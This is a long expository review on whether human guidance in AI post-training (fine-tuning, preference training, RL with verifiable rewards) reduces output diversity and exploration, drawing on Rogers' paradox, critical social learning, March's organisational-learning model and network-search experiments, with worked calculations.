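# Does human guidance narrow what AI systems explore? Models of social learning and the evidence from machine learning

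## What guidance and exploration mean, and how they are measured

Human guidance is any signal from people that shapes what an AI system does, such as examples, ratings of its answers, written instructions and suggestions about what to work on. Exploration means trying options of unknown value. Its opposite, exploitation, means using the best option known so far. An attempt used for one cannot be used for the other.

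A model guided by good examples gives good answers more often, but it may also explore less and stop producing unusual answers that would have turned out better. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether the human part of the guidance causes it. Some of the disagreement arises because they use one word, usually "collapse" or "homogenisation", for four different things.

### Four outcomes

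Output diversity falls when a model's answers to one prompt grow more alike, which is neither good nor bad in itself. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separate two sources of this fall. The first is that training removes wrong answers, which differ from one another in many ways. Losing them does no harm in a task such as arithmetic. The second is that training makes the correct answers more alike.

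A model can also lose good solutions it used to reach. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, looks at mathematics problems that a model, before training, solves less than one time in ten but has a fair chance of solving at least once in 256 tries. Training that improves the first try can make the rare correct solution so unlikely that it no longer appears in 256 tries.

Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ from training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a test by Chu and colleagues in which a model combines four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A model should handle the new values if it has learned the arithmetic, but not if it has only learned what past answers look like. How varied its answers are before the test does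 not necessarily show which it has learned.

Homogeneity is the likeness of different models or agents to each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave open-ended requests to 25 models, took 50 answers from each, and examined the 50 most similar answers to each request. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. They would all have come from one model if each model's answers had resembled only its own.

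One of these outcomes can be high while another is low. If nine agents each pursue a different method, each agent explores narrowly but the team as a whole is varied. The reverse happens when all nine try the same five methods, because each agent's exploration is varied but the agents don't differ from one another. A result about one outcome is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### Forms of guidance, from weak to strong

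A vague direction is the least restrictive kind of guidance. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran teams of nine research agents, which are AI systems that propose ideas, run experiments and build on the results with little human input. In one condition, they gave each agent a different starting direction and let it choose the method, the experiments and the order of work.

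A preference judgment fixes more. A person marks the better of two answers the model has already produced, but supplies no new answer. A demonstration supplies a whole answer for the model to imitate, and a prescribed workflow sets the steps to follow. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for instance, each agent chooses its own method but follows a set workflow. It reads a shared survey and a leaderboard, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods, writes up its top choice as a short paper, and waits for a monitor to approve the code before training a model on a fixed budget.

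This ordering is rough because it ranks signals by how much they specify, not by how much they change a system. A million preference judgments under heavy optimisation can change a model more than a handful of demonstrations. The word "human" is also imprecise. The Think version of Olmo 3, the open model family that Karouzos and colleagues study, learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other AI models, which people had chosen as teachers.

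Rewards can also come from a program that compares a final answer with the known one or runs code against tests. Every route to a passing answer earns the same reward. People still influence the reward by choosing the problems and writing the checker, but their preferences don't affect how a particular answer is scored. This makes the programmed reward a useful comparison. If models narrow just as much under it as under human judgment, the optimisation is a more likely cause than the human guidance.

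### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if the question were part of a list. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the model into an assistant, and it has three main parts.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model receives a prompt with a chosen answer, and training raises the probability of each successive word or word-piece in that answer. OpenAI's early InstructGPT recipe used on the order of 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, mostly written by other models.

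Preference training comes next, originally in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer. Under the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is exp(A's score) divided by the sum of exp(A's score) and exp(B's score), so a one-point gap predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of people, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, including any that the reward model scored too highly by mistake.

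*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO has the same mathematical objective as RLHF but is much simpler.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the programmed checker. In the common version, the model writes a small group of solutions to each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The model learns almost nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Zhou calculates that if a model solves a problem one time in a hundred, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct solution. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the model, and this can make the rare correct solution less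 likely even though it was never penalised.

Training recipes in 2026 use these same methods but combine them in more complicated ways than this sequence. Several developers now train separate specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to match them all. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3.

### The KL penalty and what beta does

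Left alone, a model under reinforcement learning will drift towards whatever scores well, including answers that exploit mistakes in the reward model. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's own answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Training then maximises

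average reward − beta × KL divergence,

where beta is a number that the developer sets. This problem has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines: require the probabilities to sum to one, set the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero, and rearrange. The result is

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / beta).

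"Base" here means the reference model, which is usually the model after SFT and not the raw base model.

Under this formula, if two answers start equally likely and one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0, the better answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when beta is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when beta is 0.1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) treat a beta of 0.001 as a realistic low setting in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. At that value the factor is exp(1000), so in practice only the better answer remains.

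If both answers are correct and earn the same reward, the exponential terms cancel and beta drops out. A correct method that started 99 times as likely as the other finishes 99 times as likely, whatever penalty the developer sets. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that training loses diversity under common settings because a concentrated result is optimal for the objective itself.

That is in tension with the usual account, in which the penalty protects variety. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one of its purposes, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under the penalty, every answer the reference model can give keeps a nonzero probability. The proof is correct, but it does little to ensure variety in practice when beta is small, because nobody will ever see an answer with a probability of exp(−1000).

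A large beta can also hurt performance. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried values from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small model with half a billion parameters. On a task called PantryPlan, a beta of 0.3 kept the diversity score at 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight tries. On another task, MathIR, the model solved 21% with the same beta, compared with 82% for a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. Keeping a model close to its starting point helps when the starting model is already good. Some developers drop the penalty altogether, as the Olmo 3 team did in its reinforcement learning stage.

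### Measuring variety

Entropy is the oldest of the measures. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into categories and add up −p × log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each category. Wen and colleagues sorted their agents' ideas into eleven families of method. If nine agents' ideas all fall into one family, the entropy is zero bits. A five–four split between two families gives just under one bit, and nine ideas in nine different families give 3.17 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of categories, which is easier to picture.

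Measured diversity depends on how answers are counted. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 answers from 15 models giving metaphors about time, and found a river in 80.5% of them. The effective number of images was 6.2. But 132 of the answers listed several metaphors, and among those that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9.

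Mean embedding distance measures how much a set of answers varies without sorting them into categories. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the distance is one minus the average similarity over all pairs. It is zero when all the answers match and near one when they have little in common.

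These scores mean little without a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts, but about 0.7 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Using unrelated prompts as the baseline can therefore make different ideas look repetitive. They criticised *Artificial Hivemind* for using that baseline, though some excess similarity remained under their stricter comparison.

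*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduces a measure that combines the two ideas. The measure starts from a table of similarities between every pair of K answers, divides the table by K, and takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting eigenvalues. This gives an effective number of distinct answers, from 1 if all are identical to K if none are related. Sixteen answers consisting of two unrelated texts, each repeated eight times, score exactly 2. When a study computes the Vendi score and the mean distance from the same embeddings, as Karouzos and colleagues do, agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

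### Measuring what a model can reach

Researchers use pass@k to measure correctness, which none of those measures captures. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each try, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the benchmark score is the average over problems. In practice, evaluators draw a larger number n of answers, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random k of the n include at least one correct answer: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

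Suppose one model has a 0.2 chance of solving each problem on any try, while another always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. The first model's pass@1 is 0.20 and its pass@16 is 1 − 0.8^16, or about 0.97. The second scores 0.70 on both, so it is better on a single try but worse when each model gets six or more. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, calls pass@1 reliability and pass@k coverage, and warns against switching between them to flatter a result. Which one matters depends on whether anything can pick the right answer out of sixteen. A proof checker can do this for a mathematician, who can therefore use the first model. Someone asking for medical advice usually has no such check and is better off with the second.

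One weakness of coverage is that guessing raises it. Choosing at random among four options gives a pass@16 of 0.99. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) raises this objection for problems with numerical answers and proposes counting only the problems on which at least a set share of attempts succeed. If that share is one half, the first model above scores zero and the second still scores 0.70.

Brittleness has no comparable standard formula. Researchers change the task, as with the playing cards, and compare scores before and after.

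### Social and individual learning

Researchers outside computing have studied the trade-off between copying and trying for longer than computer scientists have. Social learning means acquiring behaviour from others by copying, observation or teaching, and individual learning means finding out what works by trial and error. A critical social learner copies first, checks the result, and turns to individual learning only if the copied behaviour fails. The models discussed here come from the study of cultural evolution, not from Albert Bandura's psychological theory, which is also called social learning theory.

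Such a model has a simple rule for how individuals behave, from which we can work out what happens to the group. *Modelling cultural evolution* (Jansson, 2026) gives the example of diners who know nothing about the food and choose among five restaurants by how many guests each already has. If their chance of choosing a restaurant is proportional to its share of the guests, the most popular restaurant changes over the evening. If they favour crowded restaurants more than proportionally, one restaurant comes to dominate, even though the model includes no differences in quality.

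The biological models correspond only loosely to machine learning. Supervised fine-tuning resembles copying, and reinforcement learning against a checker resembles individual learning. Preference training falls between the two, because the learner makes the attempts and a teacher judges which was better. But even the language models that seem most independent first learn to copy an enormous amount of human writing, so their trial and error starts from what people have already written. The biological models also give each kind of learning a drawback. Trying for oneself is slow and risky, while copying takes little effort but can pass on outdated behaviour. These drawbacks lead to Rogers' paradox, in which low-effort copying can spread through a population without leaving it any better off.

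## When copying beats trying for oneself

### Rogers' paradox

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) starts with how rats choose food. A rat can try an unfamiliar food and see whether it falls ill, at the risk of eating poison. Or it can eat what an older rat eats, which is safer but leaves it with a narrower diet. Rogers invented a species, the snerdwump, to show that natural selection can produce the capacity to learn from others without making the species better off, contrary to what many scientists had assumed.

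In each generation some snerdwumps learn for themselves and the rest copy. In the simplest version of the model, the right behaviour is worth 1 and any other behaviour is worth nothing. An individual learner always finds the right behaviour but pays a cost c, so its payoff is 1 − c. A copier pays nothing and imitates a random member of the previous generation. Between generations the world changes with probability u, and the behaviour that used to be right becomes wrong. (Rogers had two possible environments and let some disturbances leave the right behaviour as it was, but the average payoffs follow the same formula.)

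Let p be the share of copiers and q the average chance that a copier is right. A copier is right if the world has stayed the same and the individual it copied was right. With probability 1 − p that individual had learned for itself and was certainly right. With probability p it was another copier, and was right with chance q. So

q = (1 − u) × [(1 − p) + p × q],

and solving for q gives

q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − (1 − u)p).

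Suppose c is 0.2 and u is 0.1. An individual learner gets 0.8. The first copier to appear among individual learners is right 90% of the time and gets 0.9, so copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information is older and more likely to be out of date. When 30% of the population copies, a copier gets 0.86. When about 56% copies, a copier gets 0.8, the same as an individual learner, and copying stops spreading. Everyone then gets the same as before copying appeared.

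In a more stable world that changes only once in a hundred generations, copying spreads to 96% of the population, but the average payoff is still 0.8. This is because individual learners always get 0.8, and copying keeps spreading until copiers get no more than that.

*Model 18*, an online tutorial, simulates 10,000 agents in a more general version of the model, where individual learners find the right behaviour only half the time. Copiers settle at around 80% of the population, and the average payoff fluctuates around the level that individual learners would reach alone. When the environment never changes, almost all agents become copiers and the population ends up clearly better off.

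This is a free-rider problem. A copier benefits from what others have found out but doesn't bear the loss when its copying leaves the next generation with less fresh information. Economists have found the same problem in models where people can watch each other's choices. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* explains that each person in these models has a reason to explore less and leave the exploring to others, so the group explores less than would be best for it. Experiments with people have given mixed results, though in several, people explored less in groups than alone.

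### When a designer sets the share of copying

Copying doesn't spread through an AI system by natural selection. A developer decides how much of the training consists of imitation and how much consists of trial and error. The calculation that matters for AI therefore holds p fixed and works out the average payoff of the whole population, which is

(1 − p)(1 − c) + p × q.

With c still at 0.2, the results are:

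| Share of copiers | Average payoff, world changes once in 10 generations | Average payoff, world changes once in 100 generations | Payoff in a generation when the world has just changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 60% | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

Some copying is better than none in both worlds, but heavy copying is good only in the stable one. Setting the derivative of the average payoff to zero gives the best share of copying as (1 − √(u/c)) / (1 − u), which is 33% in the changing world and 78% in the stable one. Copying helps only if u is smaller than c. For example, if trying for oneself uses up a fifth of what the right behaviour is worth, copying helps only if the world changes less often than once in five generations.

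In the changing world, the best share of copying raises the average payoff only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.82, while a share of 90% lowers it to 0.51. If these numbers are roughly realistic, a designer who is unsure how fast the world changes should probably err towards too little copying.

The last column matters most for brittleness. In the stable world, a population with 90% copiers averages 0.90, but its payoff drops to 0.08 whenever the world changes, because only the 10% who learn for themselves are then right. In the next generation, each copier has a one in ten chance of imitating one of them, so the share that is right rises to 19%. It reaches 27% a generation later and passes one half in the seventh generation. With 30% copiers, 70% of the population is right immediately after a change and 91% a generation later.

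During a long calm spell, nearly all copiers are right, so their payoff is close to 1, while individual learners still get 0.8. A designer who set the share of copying by current payoffs would raise it towards 100%. That choice would give reliable results in the short term but lead to failure later, and no measurement taken during the calm spell would show the danger.

According to Rogers, for copying to stop spreading when copiers make up 90% of a population, and for the population's behaviour to match the environment closely (a correlation of 0.9), environmental changes must come an average of 162 generations apart, or nearly 4,700 years for humans.

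### Copying the majority

The copiers described so far pick someone at random to copy. Conformist copiers prefer whatever most others are doing, like diners who choose crowded restaurants more often than in proportion to their number of guests. Jansson models this by raising the number of guests at each restaurant to a power greater than one.

Conformity can keep most of a population on an outdated behaviour after the world changes. Suppose that 90% of the population in Rogers' model copies, and that conformist copiers weight each behaviour by the square of its frequency. Almost everyone has the old behaviour when the world changes, and only the 10% who learn for themselves then have the new one. In the next generation, a random copier would pick up the new behaviour 10% of the time, but a conformist copier does so with probability 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.9²), or about 1.2%. The share of the population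 with the new behaviour rises from 10% to 11%, then stays between 11% and 12% until the world changes again, because almost nobody copies the individual learners who keep rediscovering it.

Conformity can also help. With 30% copiers, the 70% who learn individually are the majority after the change, and conformist copiers are more likely than random copiers to imitate them. In the next generation, 95% are right, compared with 91% under random copying. Conformity speeds up the spread of whatever is already common, so its effect depends on how many individual learners remain.

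Rogers' model assumes that the population survives however low its payoff falls. Whitehead and Richerson (2009) describe a model without that assumption, in which conformist copying causes the population to collapse. The arithmetic above suggests how this could happen, since a population that is 88% wrong generation after generation would struggle to sustain itself.

### Copying first and then checking

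In Rogers' model, each individual either always copies or always learns for itself. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) adds the critical social learner, which copies first and uses trial and error only if copying fails.

If everyone does this, everyone ends each generation with the right behaviour, either because the copy worked or because they replaced it. The next generation copies from them, so copies fail only when the world has changed. With the same numbers as before, that happens 10% of the time, and each failure lowers the payoff by 0.2. The average payoff is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98, well above the best fixed mixture's 0.82. Critical learners do better because they use trial and error only when copying fails.

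The figure of 0.98 depends on checks that are always correct and don't reduce the payoff. In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) explicitly assume that individuals can know that a behaviour doesn't fit the environment without knowing what would fit. If each check does reduce the payoff, critical learning stops being better than individual learning when the reduction reaches 0.18.

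Errors in the check do more damage, because the next generation copies the mistakes. Suppose the check never rejects a good behaviour but sometimes passes a bad one. If it passes half of the bad ones, the average payoff is 0.89. If it passes about seven in ten, the payoff falls below 0.8 and the population would do better without copying. If it passes nine in ten, the payoff is 0.52, about the same as when 90% of the population copies without checking.

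Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning always does better than pure copying and usually better than pure individual learning. Once common, it resists invasion by the other strategies unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying carries a much larger fitness penalty than individual learning. How often individual learning succeeds makes little difference.

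Rendell, Fogarty and Laland tested these conclusions on a grid of 6,400 individuals, some of whom could copy only their neighbours. They added the conditional social learner, which reverses the order by trying for itself first and copying only if that fails. Both mixed strategies could escape Rogers' paradox, but in some conditions individuals who copied at random and checked nothing still outcompeted both. The grid also produced a worse version of the paradox, in which copying spread even though it pushed the average payoff below what individual learners would have had on their own. This is another reason not to judge copying by how common it becomes.

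### A tournament of strategies

Random copying makes the algebra easy, but according to *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, it arguably describes only a very small minority of the social learning that people and animals do. Rendell and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, therefore looked at a much wider range of strategies. They offered a €10,000 prize for the best computer program for deciding when to copy and when to try for oneself, and received 104 entries.

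The simulated agents faced a hundred possible behaviours. A few had very high payoffs and most had low ones, and each payoff had a fixed chance of changing in every round. In each round, an agent could innovate, observe or exploit. Innovating revealed the true payoff of a random behaviour the agent didn't know. Observing showed it what another agent was doing and roughly what payoff that agent was getting, with some chance of error. Exploiting meant performing a behaviour it already knew and collecting the payoff. Every move took one round, so copying was no faster than innovating. Agents died at random after an average of 50 rounds, and those that had collected higher payoffs left more offspring with the same strategy.

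The organisers, like most of the entrants, had not expected copying to do as well as it did. The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing. When the organisers rewrote it to learn only by innovating, it came last among the ten finalists. In direct competition with the original, the rewritten version couldn't establish itself until each payoff had a 50% chance of changing in every round. Copying did this well even though 53% of observations in the first stage taught the observer nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour.

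Copying worked because the agents being copied had already selected among the behaviours they knew. An agent that knows several behaviours performs the one with the highest payoff, so an observer sees only that one, whereas an innovator gets a behaviour at random. If payoffs follow the tournament's exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the better of two random behaviours averages 1.5 and the best of five about 2.3. When the organisers removed this selection, copying performed poorly.

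Successful strategies also spent little time learning, and did most of it just after payoffs dropped, a sign that the environment had changed. The top two also gave older information less weight. They estimated a known behaviour's value as its last recorded payoff multiplied by the chance that it hadn't changed since, plus the average payoff of all behaviours multiplied by the chance that it had. If a behaviour's last payoff was 10, the average is 2, and payoffs change with probability 0.1 per round, its estimated value is about 6.7 after five rounds and about 3 after twenty.

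Part of Rogers's paradox still held in these results. The strategies that did best in competition tended to have the lowest average payoffs when they had a population to themselves. Heavy copiers took advantage of the new behaviours supplied by strategies that mixed copying with innovation, then displaced those strategies, which could lower the population's average payoff. Heavy copiers also relied on copying errors. An agent that copied wrongly acquired a random behaviour, which brought new behaviours into populations where nobody innovated. Without such errors, populations of pure copiers could not keep their payoffs high.

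In a follow-up analysis, *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) distinguished what agents knew from what they did. When more than about 70% of learning was copying, the population as a whole usually knew all hundred behaviours, but most individuals performed only one or two. Copying preserved knowledge by making many duplicates of it, sometimes for hundreds of generations. When payoffs changed more often, agents performed a wider range of behaviours. So a population can know many behaviours while performing few of them, and such a population can switch quickly when the payoff from its most common behaviour falls.

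In further simulations with 10,000 possible behaviours, this reserve of knowledge was greatest when agents copied a lot and did some innovating. It fell almost to zero when they only copied and made no errors. The 70% figure comes from correlations across simulations in which the strategies, the error rates and the speed of change all varied together, and it probably wouldn't hold in a different setting.

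### People who copy an AI that copied people

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to the model. The simulation has 1,000 people in a world that changes with probability 0.01 per step. Each person can learn individually, copy another person, or copy the AI. Individual learning carries a small penalty and succeeds about two times in three. The AI copies the whole population, so after each step its chance of giving the right answer becomes the share of people who are right. People who are right are more likely to survive to the next step.

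This model is mainly about people copying AI, which is the reverse of humans guiding AI. The AI also learns from people, but the simulation measures how well the people do. The model is still useful here because it varies factors that the older models leave out, such as how often the source of copied information is updated.

Rogers' paradox still held after the AI was added: in the long run, the share of people who were right was the same as with individual learning alone. This was true even when the AI was easier or more reliable to learn from than other people.

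Collins and colleagues then tried two safeguards. The first made the AI unavailable whenever a person could expect to do better by learning individually. This greatly reduced how much people relied on the AI but had no effect on how many were right in the long run, probably because people in the model were already moving towards whichever source worked better. The second, critical social learning, let people use the AI, see whether its answer worked, and learn for themselves if it didn't. This raised the share who were right at all three rates of change tested, though by less when the world changed very fast. Checking each answer catches individual failures that a general comparison of the sources would miss.

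Updating the AI more often helped up to a point, after which extra updates made almost no difference. When updates were too rare, people did worse, especially when the world changed quickly. A language model whose training ended months ago is roughly comparable to an AI that is updated too rarely.

The AI could also learn about the world for itself. When this took few resources and usually succeeded, people did much better whether or not they checked the AI's answers. When it took few resources but usually failed, the AI kept replacing decent second-hand information with bad conclusions of its own, and people did worse unless they checked. In this model, the value of independence from human guidance therefore depends on how often the AI's own attempts work.

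In the last set of simulations, each use of the AI multiplied a person's chance of successfully learning for themselves by 0.9, so seven uses cut it by more than half. When people could copy only the AI, the population ended up worse off than critical learners who kept their skills. When they could also copy other people, which carried a larger penalty but no loss of skill, they gradually shifted away from the AI, and the population stayed near the critical learners' level. Collins and colleagues chose the 0.9 for illustration, so the simulation shows that relying on AI could harm a population in this way, but not how strong the effect would be in practice.

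### How far a trained model resembles a copier

Rogers listed four things that the original model leaves out and that might make copying more useful. In that model, successful individuals are no more likely than others to be copied, and copiers do not prefer behaviours that work. Individuals also never improve a behaviour after copying it, and they do not choose between copying and trying according to how good the available information is.

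AI training differs from Rogers' model on at least the first three points. Developers choose whose answers an AI model imitates, as when the Olmo 3 team picked two strong models to write its worked solutions. They filter out answers that look wrong. Reinforcement learning then improves on what the AI model copied. These differences make guidance look better than Rogers' model would suggest. They also make AI training more like the tournament, where copying won because the demonstrators had already selected what to show.

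Demonstrations selected for quality can still go out of date as fast as mediocre ones, because they show what worked at the time. The tournament's agents dealt with this by learning again when their payoffs fell. A deployed language model usually keeps the same weights until its developer retrains it. It may be able to look up new facts, but it won't necessarily detect that an approach it learned in training has stopped working.

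For a trained model, the world can also change when a user brings a task that differs from the training tasks, as when the king in the card game counts as 13 instead of 10. The parameter u is then how often the model is given such tasks. It is low for a customer-service assistant that answers the same forty questions and high for a research agent working on unsolved problems. Under the fixed-share calculation, the assistant would do best with much more imitation than the agent.

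The mixture of copying and trying is also less flexible in AI training than in people. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that people learn from rewards when to copy and whom, and that this one process can explain key parts of the many strategies that researchers had catalogued separately. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that laboratory experiments by several groups have found that people copy less than would be best for them. An AI agent that learned through reward when to consult a person would be more like people than like a snerdwump, whose strategy is fixed at birth.

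Whether a model can check what it copied probably matters more than any of these differences. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with a programmed checker closely resembles critical social learning. In preference training, the check is a reward model, which sometimes approves bad answers. The calculation with imperfect checks suggests that enough of these mistakes could cancel the benefit of copying. Neither check is normally available after training. A deployed coding agent can still run tests, detect that a familiar method has failed and try another, but a model giving medical advice usually gets no information about what happened to the patient.

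Individual learning in Rogers' model also differs from trial and error in language models. A snerdwump that learns for itself always succeeds, at a fixed loss of fitness, but a language model that attempts a very hard problem may fail every time and learn almost nothing, however much computing power its developer uses. A demonstration can then supply something that trial and error would never have found, a benefit of guidance that Rogers' model cannot represent.

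The model's treatment of individual learning is just as limited. No behaviour is worth more than the right one, which is worth 1, so individual learning can only restore the payoff lost after a change. It can't discover a behaviour better than any the population has known. The model is therefore a reasonable guide to brittleness but a poor guide to exploration, in the sense of finding something new. The tournament does allow for better and worse discoveries, but all of its behaviours exist from the start and none builds on another, whereas a research agent's most useful idea may only make sense after several earlier ones.

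## How groups of learners keep or lose variety

Rogers' paradox is about how often the members of a population copy. How fast they copy and how many others they can see also affect variety, so two groups that copy equally often can end up with very different amounts of it. Researchers who study organisations and social networks have modelled both factors. In most of their models, a group can find something better than any member knew at the start, which the snerdwumps in Rogers' model could not do.

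### A shared code that learns from its members

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) models an organisation as 50 members and a code, which represents its rules, procedures and accepted beliefs. The members and the code learn from each other. The world has 30 features, each either 1 or −1, and no member observes them directly. Every member starts with a random belief about each feature (1, −1, or 0 for no opinion), and the code starts with no opinions.

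In each period, a member who disagrees with the code about a feature switches to the code's view with probability p₁. The code, in turn, moves towards the majority view among members who are right about more features than it is. If k more of these members disagree with the code than agree with it, the code keeps its view with probability (1 − p₂)^k. When p₂ is 0.5 and k is 3, for example, the code changes its view seven times in eight. The model assumes that the organisation can tell who its best-informed members are.

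Members and code grow more alike until they hold the same belief about each feature, right or wrong, and then learning stops. March ran 80 simulations of each setting and found that organisations knew more at this point if their members had learned slowly. They knew the most by far when the code learned quickly from members who learned slowly.

The reason is that the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. Suppose the code is wrong about some feature. If p₁ is 0.9, only one dissenter in a thousand still disagrees after three periods. If p₁ is 0.1, 73% still do, and the code has had three chances to learn from them. Fast learning looks better at first because the code is usually more accurate than the average member.

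For any average speed, a mixture of fast and slow learners ended up knowing more than a group in which everyone learned at that speed. While the mixed group was learning, the slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the benefit. So no member has a reason to choose to learn slowly, which is the same free-rider problem that copying creates in Rogers' model.

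New recruits can also supply variety. A recruit with random beliefs knows less than the person who left, but knows some things the code lacks. March found that moderate turnover improved the code when members learned fast and made it worse when they learned slowly.

Turnover mattered most when the world changed. In one set of runs, each feature of the world had a 2% chance of flipping in every period. At that rate, a belief that is right today and never changes has a 75% chance of being right after 17 periods and 56% after 50. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose for a while and then fell to chance level, because once everyone agreed, the code had no dissenting beliefs to learn from. Replacing a tenth of the members each period kept its knowledge at a moderate level. March notes that turnover would work much less well if the organisation recruited people who already agreed with the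 code.

A leaderboard that several research agents read and add to is roughly a code in this sense, so if March's model applies, the agents could consult it too readily. The comparison is imperfect because the members in March's model begin with different beliefs, while copies of one language model may not.

### Dense and sparse networks

Members in March's model influence each other only through the code, whereas agents in network models see what their contacts are doing and can copy them directly.

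These models usually treat a problem as a landscape, where each possible solution is a location and its payoff is the height. On a smooth landscape, anyone who keeps making small improvements reaches the top. A rugged landscape has many local peaks, which are solutions that no small change improves even though better ones exist elsewhere.

Copying can trap a group on a local peak. Suppose a solution is a pair of digits, each 0 or 1, and searchers can change one digit at a time. The pair 00 scores 5, 01 and 10 score 3, and 11 scores 8. Someone at 00 is stuck, because either change lowers the score. Someone at 01 has a lower score but is one change away from 11, the best solution. If that person copies a colleague at 00 to raise their score from 3 to 5, both are stuck.

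*The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, the working paper behind Lazer and Friedman's 2007 article, describes a simulation in which agents copy others more successful than themselves. On complex problems, networks that spread information quickly did better than slow ones in the short run but worse in the long run. Slow networks gave agents time to explore different solutions before a good early one reached everyone.

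Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, tested this idea on people and found the opposite. They ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 searched a two-dimensional map for the point with the highest payoff. In every group, each person played 15 rounds and could see the choices and payoffs of three others. The researchers arranged these links in eight ways, so that information took an average of 2.2 to 3.9 steps to get from one person to another. Groups with shorter average paths earned more, even on complex landscapes.

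*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reanalysed 232 of these games. Each extra step of average distance went with a payoff about 4.7 points lower. This is unlikely to be chance if each game counts as a separate observation (p = 0.01), but the evidence is weaker if each network does (p = 0.08). The direction of the human result is clear enough, but it rests on only eight networks.

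One explanation for the conflict is that the simulated agents and the people copied in different ways. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, put 100 simulated agents on ten networks, including those from both earlier studies. The agents were critical social learners. Each one looked at a few contacts and picked out one solution. If that solution scored higher than the agent's own, the agent adopted it. Otherwise the agent changed one digit of its own solution and kept the change if it raised the score.

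In some groups, agents copied the best solution among their contacts, and in others they copied the most common one. On rugged landscapes, sparse networks did better when agents copied the best solution, as Lazer and Friedman had found, while dense networks did better when agents copied the most common one, as Mason and Watts had found. On every network, agents who copied the most common solution among three contacts also did better than agents who copied the best of three. On a smooth landscape, every strategy eventually reached the top, and copying the best solution got there first.

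When agents copy the best solution they see, one good early solution spreads to everybody. If they copy the most common one instead, a solution has to become fairly common before others adopt it, and until then they keep searching for themselves. Having less information helped for a similar reason. On rugged landscapes, agents who looked at three contacts did better in the long run than agents who looked at nine.

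Barkoczi and Galesic's agents compared payoffs before adopting anything, so a common but inferior solution could not displace a better one. This explains the apparent contradiction with the earlier calculation, in which conformity kept a population on an outdated behaviour.

Barkoczi and Galesic think the people in the 2012 experiment probably followed the most common choice, because they were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their neighbours shared. This is plausible but not established, since nobody recorded the strategies directly.

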